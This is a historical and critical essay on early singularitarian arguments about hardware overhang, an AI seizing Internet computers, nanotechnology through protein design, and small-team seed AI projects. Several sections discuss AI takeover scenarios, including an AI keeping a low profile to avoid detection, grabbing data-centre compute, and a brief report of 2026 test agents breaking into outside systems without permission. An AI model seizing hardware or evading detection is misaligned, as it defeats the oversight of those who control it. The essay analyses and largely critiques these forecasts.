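A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when someone finds the right software and that the software can use immediately. In *early retirement how soon*, a writer for the Foresight Institute wondered whether the "secret sauce" of AI might arrive when the processing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful.

Suppose the hardware needed to run an AI exists ten years before the software does, and computing power doubles every 18 months. Ten years allows about 6.7 doublings, so the AI would start with about a hundred times the computing power it needs (2^6.7 ≈ 100). It could run a hundred copies of itself or, if its thinking can be split into parallel tasks, run one copy a hundred times as fast, completing a year's thought in less than four days. A delay of five years gives a factor of 10, and twenty years gives 10,000.

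A later arrival therefore means a faster takeoff. It is also hard to argue both that AI is many decades away and that its first version will be short of hardware, because by then the early programs will either have computing power to spare or be so wasteful that better code could free up much of it.

But the argument is weak for the early dates that some singularitarians favoured. By Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's computing power, the fastest supercomputer of 2005 was nearly 400 times too slow to match it. An AI finished that year would have had no spare computing power on any single machine, unless it could think with far less computing than a brain uses. Moravec's lower estimate left a little to spare, but he pointed out that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human being when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Bostrom allowed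 up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines to themselves.

In August 2001, Hixson guessed in *The Dazzle Effect* that any reasonably profitable business that wanted to could assemble enough computing power for AI by mid-2002, and that the obstacle was software. For anyone who accepted the higher estimates of the brain's computing power and still expected AI within a few years, the Internet was the obvious place to look for the missing hardware.

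### Taking over the Internet

*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen 1996), an essay that another subscriber reposted on SL4 in 2002, describes an early version of the scenario. Dan Clemmensen expected the first intelligence modestly above human level to be a partnership between a computer system and one or more people, because that needed no breakthrough in the science of mind. It would depend on software running on Internet computers, and would rewrite that software "within a few hours at most" to make the best possible use of every machine it could reach, probably all of them. It would then buy controlling interests in suitable companies and order more computers.

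Leitl wrote in July 1998 that a small program, not itself conscious, might take over a future network in minutes if security remained as bad as it was in 1998. He thought the computers and connections of the time were far too weak for this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later described the theft of the world's hardware as a classic early step in stories of AI takeover. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (2016), Grace wrote that this step takes an AI from the level of a very good hacker to "my brain is one of the main things happening on Planet Earth".

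People were already lending their computers to strangers, which made the idea easier to believe. In 1997 Bostrom mentioned a plan to have a hundred thousand volunteers install a screen saver, so that their computers would together perform 10¹³ operations a second, several times as many as the fastest supercomputer of the time. SETI@home began using volunteers' computers in 1999 to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and Folding@home used the same method to study proteins. The Foresight Institute passed on news of ProcessTree, a company that planned to pay towards people's Internet bills in exchange for their spare processor time.

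Spike Jones asked whether a seed AI built in 2001 would have too little hardware for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that May that the Internet already had enough computing power for a smarter-than-human mind. He said the hardware would either be sufficient for a hard takeoff or insufficient for the AI to do anything but "hum around" without much effect on society, so there would be no slow Singularity in either case. He left out an AI with enough hardware to be useful and profitable but not enough to take off, which is roughly what companies went on to build.

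Two days later, in *Re: making microsingularities*, Robert Bradbury (2001) checked the arithmetic. He assumed that a brain does at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that the network had 10¹⁰ machines doing 10⁹ each, so an AI would need one machine in a thousand. But ten billion machines was more than the number of people in the world. With half a billion, which is probably closer, the network's total falls to 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and the AI needs one machine in fifty. If Yudkowsky's figure of 10¹⁷ for the brain is used instead, it needs one in five.

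Even so, the potential gain looked enormous. A group with a thousand ordinary PCs had about 10¹² operations a second. If its AI seized the other half a billion PCs, it would have 500,000 times as much computing power. That is 19 doublings, or about 28 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling.

More hardware could also help an AI whose progress had stalled. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose next planned improvements would take fifty years. If it took over the Internet's poorly defended computers, it might recover without any new ideas. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might let an AI of middling design improve itself only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. In this case the extra hardware would speed up self-improvement but would not by itself produce a takeoff in hours.

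### Slow links

Adding up processors assumes that they can work together. James Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, was baffled that so many knowledgeable people accepted this. He argued that slow links with long delays were unsuitable for a very large share of algorithms and for essentially every plausible AI design, and that most problems would run slower if spread over the Internet. In a second message, he added that a distributed system's performance peaks and then falls as machines join it, and that slow networks and complex problems make it peak earlier.

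A simple model, not his, shows how this happens. Suppose a job takes one machine a million seconds, n machines share it equally, and each machine adds a tenth of a second of coordination. The total time is then

T = 1,000,000/n + 0.1n

| Machines | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10,010 |
| 3,162 | 632 |
| 100,000 | 10,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,001 |

The job finishes about 1,600 times as fast on 3,162 machines as on one, but 100,000 machines finish it no faster than 100. An AI that understood this would choose not to take most of the machines it could steal. Rogers himself made the point that a seed AI would know enough to calculate whether spreading out was worth it.

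Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't want to develop an AI on the Internet at first. But he argued that if a human programmer can write distributed code at all, a reasonably mature seed AI that started on a tightly linked cluster could adapt itself fairly easily. Rogers objected that the limits were mathematical, not a matter of skill, and asked how an AI would get round them "without invoking magic".

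Yudkowsky then made a better argument, proposing that the AI send out many independent packages of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. This would let it have large, very slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones, but not larger fast ones. He used S for the ratio of communication delay to the time one computing element takes for a single step. S is about 1 in the brain but millions or more on the Internet, since a one-gigahertz processor takes 20 million steps while it waits 20 milliseconds for a message. The next day Yudkowsky conceded that some thoughts need a low S, because nobody can predict which parts will have to communicate at once. Those thoughts would stay on one machine, and only the rest of the mind would be spread across the network.

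This answer is reasonable for some kinds of self-improvement. Testing a million small changes to a program is mostly independent work, so each machine can try its own and return the results. But Yudkowsky also said that we couldn't learn from an analysis of network delays how inefficient the AI's thinking would become, and that uncertainty doesn't support his case. Redesigning the AI's architecture, the step he considered decisive, seems impossible to split among machines, since a change in one part may affect all the others.

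Slow connections would also make it hard to spread a human-like mind across many computers. In April 2002 Leitl estimated that six million American computers had cable modems, with speeds up to 40 kilobytes a second. On Bostrom's figures, a machine doing 10⁹ operations a second could simulate about 1,000 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses receiving 100 signals a second, for a total of 500 million signals a second. If most of these came from neurons on other machines, at one byte each, the traffic would be more than 10,000 times what the modem could carry. Leitl suggested reducing the traffic by simulating more neurons on each machine, so that more of the connections stay inside it, but that would require more powerful machines.

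Leitl had been sceptical at first. In *AIs on the Internut*, Leitl (2001) listed weak processors, slow links and the shape of the network as obstacles. The network branched out from a backbone like a tree, but a mind would work better on a mesh of neighbours with a few long connections. He thought all this might change over several decades but added, "how can I tell?" By 2002 he was more worried. He wrote that many of the tasks in creating an AI were independent, and that Folding@home already computed for about a day between brief connections. He still thought people were "very probably safe" for the time being, because creating a superintelligence would take a very large engineering effort and wouldn't happen by accident.

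Hal Finney noticed that the AI couldn't start if it needed the network to become superhuman but had to be superhuman already to redesign itself for such an awkward machine. He and Yudkowsky saw a way out, since the AI would need exceptional ability only in software design. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI too weak to use the network would have to wait until somebody could buy a big enough supercomputer. But he thought this unlikely, since he expected the network to save only a few months. Rogers's objection therefore weakens a forecast that depends on the network, which Yudkowsky's did not if he was right about how little hardware a mind needs.

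In the same month as Leitl's post, Mike Linksvayer (2002), in *Re: [MURG] meets [POLITICS]*, suggested that an AI running slowly across the network could move its most urgent work into a few data centres with fast connections and begin to run at closer to human speed. He wondered how much a brilliant AI could accomplish at a thousandth of human speed, when a day of human thinking would take it almost three years.

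### Being noticed

In December 1999 Leitl objected that an AI spread across the network would generate a lot of strange traffic between the infected machines. People would notice and take countermeasures, so the AI would have to keep a low profile, which would make it slower and less intelligent for at least one or two generations of hardware. Leitl also guessed that an AI could grow unnoticed only once every game console was about as powerful as Blue Gene, which IBM was then planning to run at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The PlayStation 5, released in 2020, performs about 10¹³ operations a second.

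Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without help, provided some real evidence. Keith Henson's *The emergence of AI* (2004) quoted news reports on Slammer, which infected about 75,000 computers in ten minutes in January 2003 and at first doubled in number every 8.5 seconds. Code Red, in 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double, which Henson thought might be slow enough for people to respond.

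Slammer is good evidence that software can spread faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario. At 10⁹ operations a second each, 75,000 machines provide 7.5 × 10¹³, slightly less than Moravec's low estimate for one brain. Slammer was also tiny, whereas an AI program of one gigabyte, small by later standards, would take about seven hours to reach a single machine at 40 kilobytes a second. The worm was also hard to miss, since at its height half of all Internet signals failed to arrive and Bank of America's cash machines stopped working.

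Clemmensen had argued that if people did notice, shutting down the networks would cause havoc because nearly all economic activity would depend on them. He also thought a shutdown would probably fail if the AI already controlled more than a few computers. Leitl's objection still holds, because an AI being hunted on a few scattered computers would not be a superintelligence with the whole network at its disposal.

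Some versions of the scenario involved no break-ins. In September 2007, Goertzel asked on SL4 why anyone would install or trust such software. Daniel Burfoot (2007) replied in *Re: Scenario for early hard takeoff*, proposing a service that would store people's photos and films across many home computers. Users would get reliable storage, and the system would get processing power and an immense amount of data to learn from. This deals with the problem of detection, but a service that people must be persuaded to join one at a time is unlikely to spread within hours.

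### When the spare machines run out

An overhang is a one-time gain, because once the AI has taken every machine it can use, it needs better code or new hardware to improve further. Bradbury doubted that even taking those machines would help it much. He argued that if the whole network amounted to one human mind, the AI would have no spare capacity to make copies of itself, vary them and discard the failures. Humans, each with one such mind, had not worked out how to improve their own intelligence, so he expected only slow evolution.

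An AI can't speed up the factories that make new hardware just by thinking faster. Clemmensen thought that even a human-level intelligence could buy the companies, order new machine tools and add computers within a few days to three weeks. That is much too optimistic for chips, because a modern chip factory takes years to build and, as Bostrom noted in the late 1990s, could cost over $2 billion. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to bypass the factories, so the claim that hardware would never slow the takeoff also rested partly on nanotechnology.

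### Did an overhang exist in 2005?

The brain estimates covered the computing power needed to run a mind that has already learned. Moravec distinguished this from training. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies came to build AI in a similar way, and training accounted for most of the computing power missing from the brain estimates.

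The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Blue Gene/L at its 2005 speed would have needed about 2,400 years to perform that many. Half a billion home computers at 10⁹ operations a second would have needed about 15 months if they had worked together perfectly. But processors must constantly exchange data during this kind of training, which is why companies put them in one building with very fast links. The computing power was on the network, as Yudkowsky had said, but Rogers was right that this kind of training couldn't have used it.

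So there was no overhang in 2005 for the methods that eventually worked. A better method might need far less computing power. With one a thousand times as efficient, Blue Gene/L could have finished in about two and a half years. Nobody can rule out such a method, and a seed AI is supposed to find methods like that, but the possibility is not evidence that the hardware of 2005 was sufficient.

By 2026, the largest AI data centres drew about a gigawatt of electricity. An AI chip of this decade does around 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses between one and two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. One such site can therefore do close to 10²¹ operations a second. That is within the range AI Impacts gave for all the computers in the world at the end of 2015, from 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹, though its page, posted as *global computing capacity*, is marked as out of date. AI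 Impacts calculated that the world's hardware in 2015 could have run 200 to 1,500 human-like minds if each needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the median estimate. Moravec's lower estimate would give at least two million.

Companies built these data centres for software that already existed and keep them busy, so they are not an overhang of the old kind. A different kind may exist, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. To train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a company needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If one copy needs 10¹³ operations a second to run, the same chips could in theory run 230,000 copies the day after training ends. Whoever controls the data centre can put those copies to work immediately, and an AI seeking more computing power would gain much more there than from home computers, most of which couldn't hold a large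 model.

In 2026 AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission during tests. This confirms one part of the old scenario, that software can break into unsecured machines on its own. But the agents used those systems much as a human intruder would, while the models directing them kept running on their developers' chips. The agents did not extend their own minds onto the captured machines or become more intelligent by breaking in.

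## Nanotechnology as the route to physical power and as a deadline

An AI that had captured every computer it could reach would still be unable to build anything. Yudkowsky expected it to gain that ability within days through nanotechnology, using machines that build things atom by atom. He also expected people to develop such machines without an AI's help by about 2010 and destroy civilization with them, so he thought the AI had to come soon.

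### From a protein to a factory

The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assemblers" would hold reactive molecules in place so that they bonded exactly where the designer wanted. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they join amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions.

Yudkowsky thought proteins offered a short cut to nanotechnology. In a 1999 passage in *Staring into the Singularity*, he pointed out that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into the matching protein, but didn't know which protein to make. With a time machine, he wrote, they could fetch a 100K message describing the right protein, which would build a device to "give us nanotechnology overnight". Ben Garfinkel quotes the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's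 forecasting record.

A superintelligence would take the place of the time machine by designing the protein, having it synthesized, and using it to build a first device, which would build better ones. Yudkowsky had already written in *Singularity Analysis* that solving the protein folding problem (predicting the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into) was one of the achievements that would sharply increase an AI's power.

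The figure of 100K is generous. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so each link takes about 4.3 bits to specify, and 100 kilobytes could describe about 500 proteins of 350 links each. But there are about 10⁴⁵⁵ possible chains of that length. The message is short, but that doesn't indicate how hard it would be to find or how many experiments the search would take.

The forecast of days relies on machines that copy themselves. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, the physicist Richard Jones (2008) gives the example of building a replacement pancreas, which would need at least 80 billion cells of about 10¹⁴ atoms each. A single machine placing a million atoms a second would take about 250 billion years. If that machine contained a billion atoms, it could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, and after 53 doublings, or about 15 hours, the copies would contain more atoms than the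 pancreas. This assumes that raw materials and energy arrive as fast as the machines can use them.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once an AI had the right nanotechnology. That is 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. The growth rate is no stranger than the pancreas example, but both assume that the first self-copying machine already exists.

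### The 2010 deadline

The predicted dates for nanotechnology came partly from news of laboratory work. Researchers had positioned single atoms with microscope probes and had recently formed chemical bonds that way. Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010" and believed Drexler was by then giving a rough date of 2013.

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with an even chance by 2012, but had moved the midpoint to "2010, or earlier" after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. For each date, he assumed that work would continue at its current pace and that none of the other technologies would arrive first to help. On those figures nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI, so he wanted to speed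 up AI. He thought this was feasible because AI was relatively easy to invest in, while uploading was too far behind to catch up. He based his target of 2005 to 2010 for the seed AI on the danger from nanotechnology rather than on an estimate of how long the programming would take.

He called deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty". He expected powerful organizations to develop nanotechnological weapons at full speed and use them at once for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to seize control of them. He feared war more than "grey goo", the accidental spread of machines that consume everything to make copies of themselves. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. Despite this confidence, he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology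 would go through or what it could do at each one.

Yudkowsky quoted Mitchell Porter's phrase for the situation, "The race between superweapons and superintelligence." Yudkowsky thought civilization would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, even if that took a million years and many rounds of war and recovery. This argument leaves out the possibility that a civilization learns to control its weapons and lasts without creating superintelligence. It also includes no date, so the case for hurrying depended entirely on the nanotechnology forecast. As Garfinkel understands it, this forecast was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute.

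Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before superintelligence. He proposed designing in advance both survival stations in space and a "brute force" seed AI, which would use the enormous computing power of nanotechnological computers to make up for its lack of intelligence. If that worked, superintelligence would arrive soon after such computers. Nanotechnology and superintelligence might therefore each quickly produce the other, and the danger lay in the time between them.

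Earlier accounts did not always give this order of events. *Nanotechnology*, a message from about 1996 that recommends *Staring into the Singularity*, describes superhuman minds arriving before nanotechnology becomes familiar. Drexler, who also feared the weapons, instead wanted the United States and its allies to develop the technology first. He compared failing to do so to "unilateral disarmament".

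### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a machine placing single atoms would need several "fingers" to control each atom and its neighbours. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

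Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler objected that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and he argued that enzymes and ribosomes show that precise chemistry doesn't require a separate grip on every atom.

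Smalley then argued instead that enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that water would destroy, and they can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that his factories would use no enzymes and that computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry machine. Because the molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would never start. He predicted up to millions of steps a second, with the reliability of a digital switch. In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

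Drexler won the argument about Smalley's "fingers" objection. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which wanted governments to prepare for the technology, also concluded that Smalley had failed to show why it couldn't work, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003). But rebutting Smalley's objection didn't produce a working machine. Smalley's question about the list of reactions needed experiments, and Drexler answered mainly with calculations. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought Smalley had misunderstood key points, but he couldn't see why schemes Drexler had worked out for carefully chosen materials should extend to practically every element, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*.

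Smalley's point about water matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's shortcut because it starts with proteins and has to end with machines that can build almost anything. Drexler also proposed to start in solution. He would use self-assembling molecular machines to gain limited control over reactions, then build systems with greater control, which he described as a coordinated engineering effort in many stages. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to get through those stages in days, and neither Drexler nor Smalley discussed whether it could.

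### Jones and the replies

Jones wrote his 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the singularity. He accepted that very small machines were possible, since cells are full of them, but he objected to copying the rigid gears and motors of ordinary engineering at that scale. Inside a cell, water behaves like thick molasses, moving molecules constantly batter every part, and surfaces that come close tend to stick together. Nobody knew whether complex rigid machines, even diamond ones, could survive there. He thought that if they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

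In the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, a contributor replied that Jones had never claimed that rigid nanomachines violated the laws of physics, although that claim appeared on the magazine's contents page. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech* accused Jones of attacking a straw man, saying that Drexler's supporters had known since the 1990s that Drexler's first designs were naive.

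Michael Anissimov made a better objection in the comments on Jones's *Coming soon (or not)*. He argued that the factories could sit in a vacuum, cooled by liquid helium if necessary, and still pay for themselves by mass-producing solar cells and more factories. Jones answered that existing industrial processes that needed a very high vacuum or liquid helium were "very, very painful and expensive". Anissimov's point still holds if the factories can cheaply build their own pumps and refrigerators, but that assumes the self-copying machinery that was in dispute.

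Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who worked on designs for building with diamond, called several of Jones's points "research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that this was a matter of opinion until the show had started. The Nanofactory Collaboration, to which Freitas belonged, had been compiling a list of unsolved problems since 2001 and considered it almost certainly incomplete. The list is hard to reconcile with a finished technology by 2010, though it doesn't show that the project would fail.

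### Proteins and assemblers in 2026

In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones said that researchers could increasingly build nanoscale structures from DNA but not yet from proteins. He agreed with Drexler that soft, biological materials were the most promising place to start. He found it "completely unclear" how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds.

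Work on proteins has since advanced quickly. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. David Baker, whose laboratory had designed a protein with a new fold in 2003, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. By 2025 his group could design enzymes from scratch for multi-step reactions, though it still had to make and test many candidates.

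Molecular manufacturing has advanced much less. Researchers can place individual atoms with a scanning microscope, for instance to put phosphorus atoms into silicon for experimental quantum computers, but only slowly and in a vacuum. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory that can build another nanofactory.

| Step in Yudkowsky's route | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
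| Predict a protein's shape | works for a large share of proteins |
| Design a protein for a chosen task | works for some tasks, with laboratory testing |
| Use proteins to build a general assembler | nobody has done it |
| Have assemblers copy themselves and build large objects | nobody has done it |

AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky's belief that a computer could solve the folding problem. But AlphaFold is a specialized program, far from superintelligent, and nanotechnology did not quickly follow. It also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. An AI looking for a protein that builds assemblers would have no comparable collection of working assemblers to learn from.

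### After 2010

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was badly wrong. The technology did not arrive by 2010, or within the far wider range to which he had given 95% odds. News of experiments with single atoms had been a poor guide to when anyone could build a factory based on them. The case for finishing a seed AI by 2010 lost its main support, because there were no nanotechnological weapons to get ahead of. It remains unknown whether people would have used such weapons, as he feared.

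His claim that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology within days is untested, since nobody has built one, but it is less plausible than it looked in 1999. If unaided researchers had been about ten years from an assembler, a far more intelligent mind might well have finished the work quickly. More than 25 years later, there is evidently much more work left than he thought. Jones blamed slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, and estimated that investment in scanning tunnelling microscopy alone had reached about £1 billion. An AI might extract more from existing data than people have, as AlphaFold did, but it would still have to wait for any experiments it needed. And if rigid nanomachines work only in a few special conditions, greater intelligence won't change that.

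A takeoff in software doesn't need nanotechnology and would still count as hard by Yudkowsky's August 2001 definition. Without nanotechnology, the AI would have to get physical power by other means, such as hiring people, buying companies or directing robots. That might still give it a great deal of power, but only as fast as people and machines could build and deliver what it ordered.

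## Whether a small team could build it

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, but the Singularity Institute started with hardly any money or staff. He came to believe that a few programmers might be enough, mainly because he thought AI research lacked theory rather than labour. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he repeated a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that success would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped to supply the missing theory himself, as Drexler had for nanotechnology. He thought his existing ideas were enough, though he was sure he would laugh at them in five years.

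The idea of a seed AI also seemed to reduce the work, because the programmers would only have to bring the mind to the point where it could take over its own development. Nobody knew whether that point would come after 5% of the work, which would save nearly all the labour, or after 95%, which would save almost none.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that Yudkowsky also argued from biology, pointing out in a 2011 debate with Hanson that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. That limit alone doesn't show that a small team could write the program, because 750 megabytes of source code would be about 25 million lines, as much as a large operating system. But presumably only part of the genome describes the brain. If that part were 1%, the program would have 250,000 lines,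 and a few good programmers could write it in several years if they knew what to write.

However, 6 billion bits can't list the brain's hundred trillion connections. The genome has to encode rules for growing a brain that then learns, and most of what an adult can do depends on years of experience. A short program may also be very hard to find, like the protein that Yudkowsky hoped would lead to nanotechnology.

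### From an industry to a private team

In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a private effort probably wouldn't be fast enough and that "it'll take an industry". He thought a mind required an enormous amount of original design, more than any one project could produce, and he rejected the older view that AI needed only a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware or knowledge.

Volunteers would therefore write the core software as open source, which anyone can use and improve. They would build the Flare language and Aicore, a framework that gave ordinary programs some ability to reason. Businesses would adopt Aicore because it made software cheaper to develop, and would write modules for their own fields, such as cash-flow analysis. Once this industry existed, a central project called Elisson would build the seed AI. When Elisson looked ready, the institute would quietly spend a couple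 of million dollars to rent the best available supercomputer for a few days.

Yudkowsky estimated what the institute could do at each level of funding, and warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses.

| Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | legal work to register as a non-profit |
| about $100,000 to $1 million | at least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
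| about $10 million | development teams, writers and perhaps a minimal Elisson project |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | full research on Elisson and a good chance of beating nanotechnology |

He thought $100,000 would get the work started, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. He didn't expect two programmers to reach the Singularity, but he wrote that a couple of dozen people probably could, given unlimited time. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a mind was too complex for any one project.

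Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year and have Aicore do "something cool" within two to three years. A version fit for business would take another year, and he expected no substantial number of users before four years had passed. That left six years before the 2010 target for the rest of the work, including the seed AI. He called all these times wild guesses and saw no point in scheduling the later, harder stages.

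Yudkowsky soon dropped the industry from his main plan, keeping it as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected. The Foresight Institute's website carried his announcement of a new design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, which described how to build a general intelligence that could rewrite its own source code. In a later note on the plan, he wrote that this improved understanding made it possible that a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. His estimate of the labour had fallen a long way, but there was no working program to test it against.

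### The Flare language

The institute launched Flare on 24 July 2001, and Yudkowsky announced that Dmitriy Myshkin had agreed to lead it. The project listed five people, including Yudkowsky as the author of its specifications.

The Flare programming language would store programs and data in XML, a format that labels each piece of information with tags. A programmer or an AI could attach a note to any part of a program without breaking the program. In *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that existing tools were inadequate for AI and that Flare would let an AI examine and tinker with its own code.

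The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), written when the programming language was still a proposal, begins with the heading "Earth needs Flare". It predicts that Flare will solve problems no other language could realistically handle, and that merely learning to read it will change how people program.

The team never finished Flare. Yudkowsky had chosen it as the most conventional job on his list, one he could hand to any competent and creative programmer, so its failure matters more than that of an ordinary side project. It was supposed to give the institute an early success and attract volunteers for the harder work. It was also the one part of the plan with an early deadline, and the estimate was badly wrong. The failure doesn't show that a small team couldn't build an AI, since a seed AI might not need a new language.

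### A few brilliant people

By 2005, Yudkowsky expected the team to work in Java, a standard commercial language. His essay "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" set out what he wanted from recruits and described a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the length of the project, the number of programmers and how clever they had to be. He thought the institute's theory, an unpublished successor to *Levels of Organization*, was deep enough to save time and allow a smaller team, but "those few people will have to be brilliant". He said he knew people who had understood *Levels of Organization* at the first attempt and still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

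He did allow for less exceptional helpers, since a decent programmer could do tasks separate from the deep problems. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), Jeff Kaufman reported that a machine-learning researcher considered the essay clearly the work of a crank, and that Kaufman himself had at first taken it for a parody. Those reactions were to the essay's tone and don't show that the theory was wrong. The more serious problem was that the theory was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check whether it saved any labour.

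Michael Wilson, another would-be AI designer, gave a practical reason for keeping the core team small. In 2005 he argued that general AI is very hard to explain and doesn't divide into parts that people can work on separately. He had tried designing one with other people and found that collaboration didn't work for anything beyond trivial designs. He expected the first such AI to come from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out the instructions.

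Justin Corwin, who signed his SL4 messages with the address of Peter Voss's AI company, called this a theory without any evidence. He gave the example of Google, which looks like a simple idea by two graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They did not design the computer clusters, the file system or the software for splitting up large jobs, which determined what Google could do. Corwin also thought that people working alone get stuck on their own mistakes. He thought AI needed several people doing important work on the core and a culture to support them, though not a department the size of Microsoft's.

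Wilson was describing how people find a design, and Corwin was describing how they turn one into something that works, so both can be right. The small-team forecast holds only if turning the design into a working system is also a small job.

### Goertzel's and Voss's projects

Goertzel and Voss got further than the institute in that they started companies and had people writing AI software. Goertzel's Webmind, a dot-com business with dozens of employees, closed in 2001 after the market for internet companies collapsed and its funding ran out. He and some former colleagues continued with a smaller company, Novamente, and did contract work to help pay for it. Part of their software later went into OpenCog, an open-source project.

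Webmind therefore didn't test what a handful of people could do. Its closure isn't strong evidence against Goertzel's design either, because the company ran out of money before anyone could tell what the finished system would do. Novamente and OpenCog are better evidence because they developed related ideas for many more years, and neither produced an AI that took off. In October 2010 Goertzel was still defending his project against critics influenced by the institute, as he recounted in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

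Voss ran a much smaller operation. His December 2002 advertisement, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002), sought one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to design, run and analyse training and tests for his company, Adaptive AI. It offered mostly shares and "satisfaction", with a little cash, and gave no date for a finished AI. Voss later moved into commercial products, including software that answered customers' telephone calls. His system was useful to businesses, but it didn't redesign itself to become more intelligent than its makers.

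LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry lists the Singularity Institute, OpenCog and Adaptive AI as organizations pursuing a seed AI. It was written while these projects were active and says nobody was known to have built one.

### A brain in a box in a basement

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 posts and a transcript of their 2011 debate. In the debate, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he tended to imagine. In that scenario, a team much like the small AI projects of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with published research, and works in its basement until the AI is clever enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows.

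Besides the size of the genome, Yudkowsky relied on the difference between people and chimpanzees. Their brains have similar architectures, yet chimpanzees do no science, so he concluded that a small improvement in architecture can make an enormous difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because a human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. People also inherit what earlier generations learned, and a person who grew up without language or teaching wouldn't do much science.

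He added that natural selection is a simple algorithm and still produced the human mind. This shows that a simple process can succeed, but selection ran for hundreds of millions of years on vast numbers of animals, and a small team would have to find a much shorter search.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what Hanson called content, the knowledge a mind uses. He also repeated that most tools need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's group had invented the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the group would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer.

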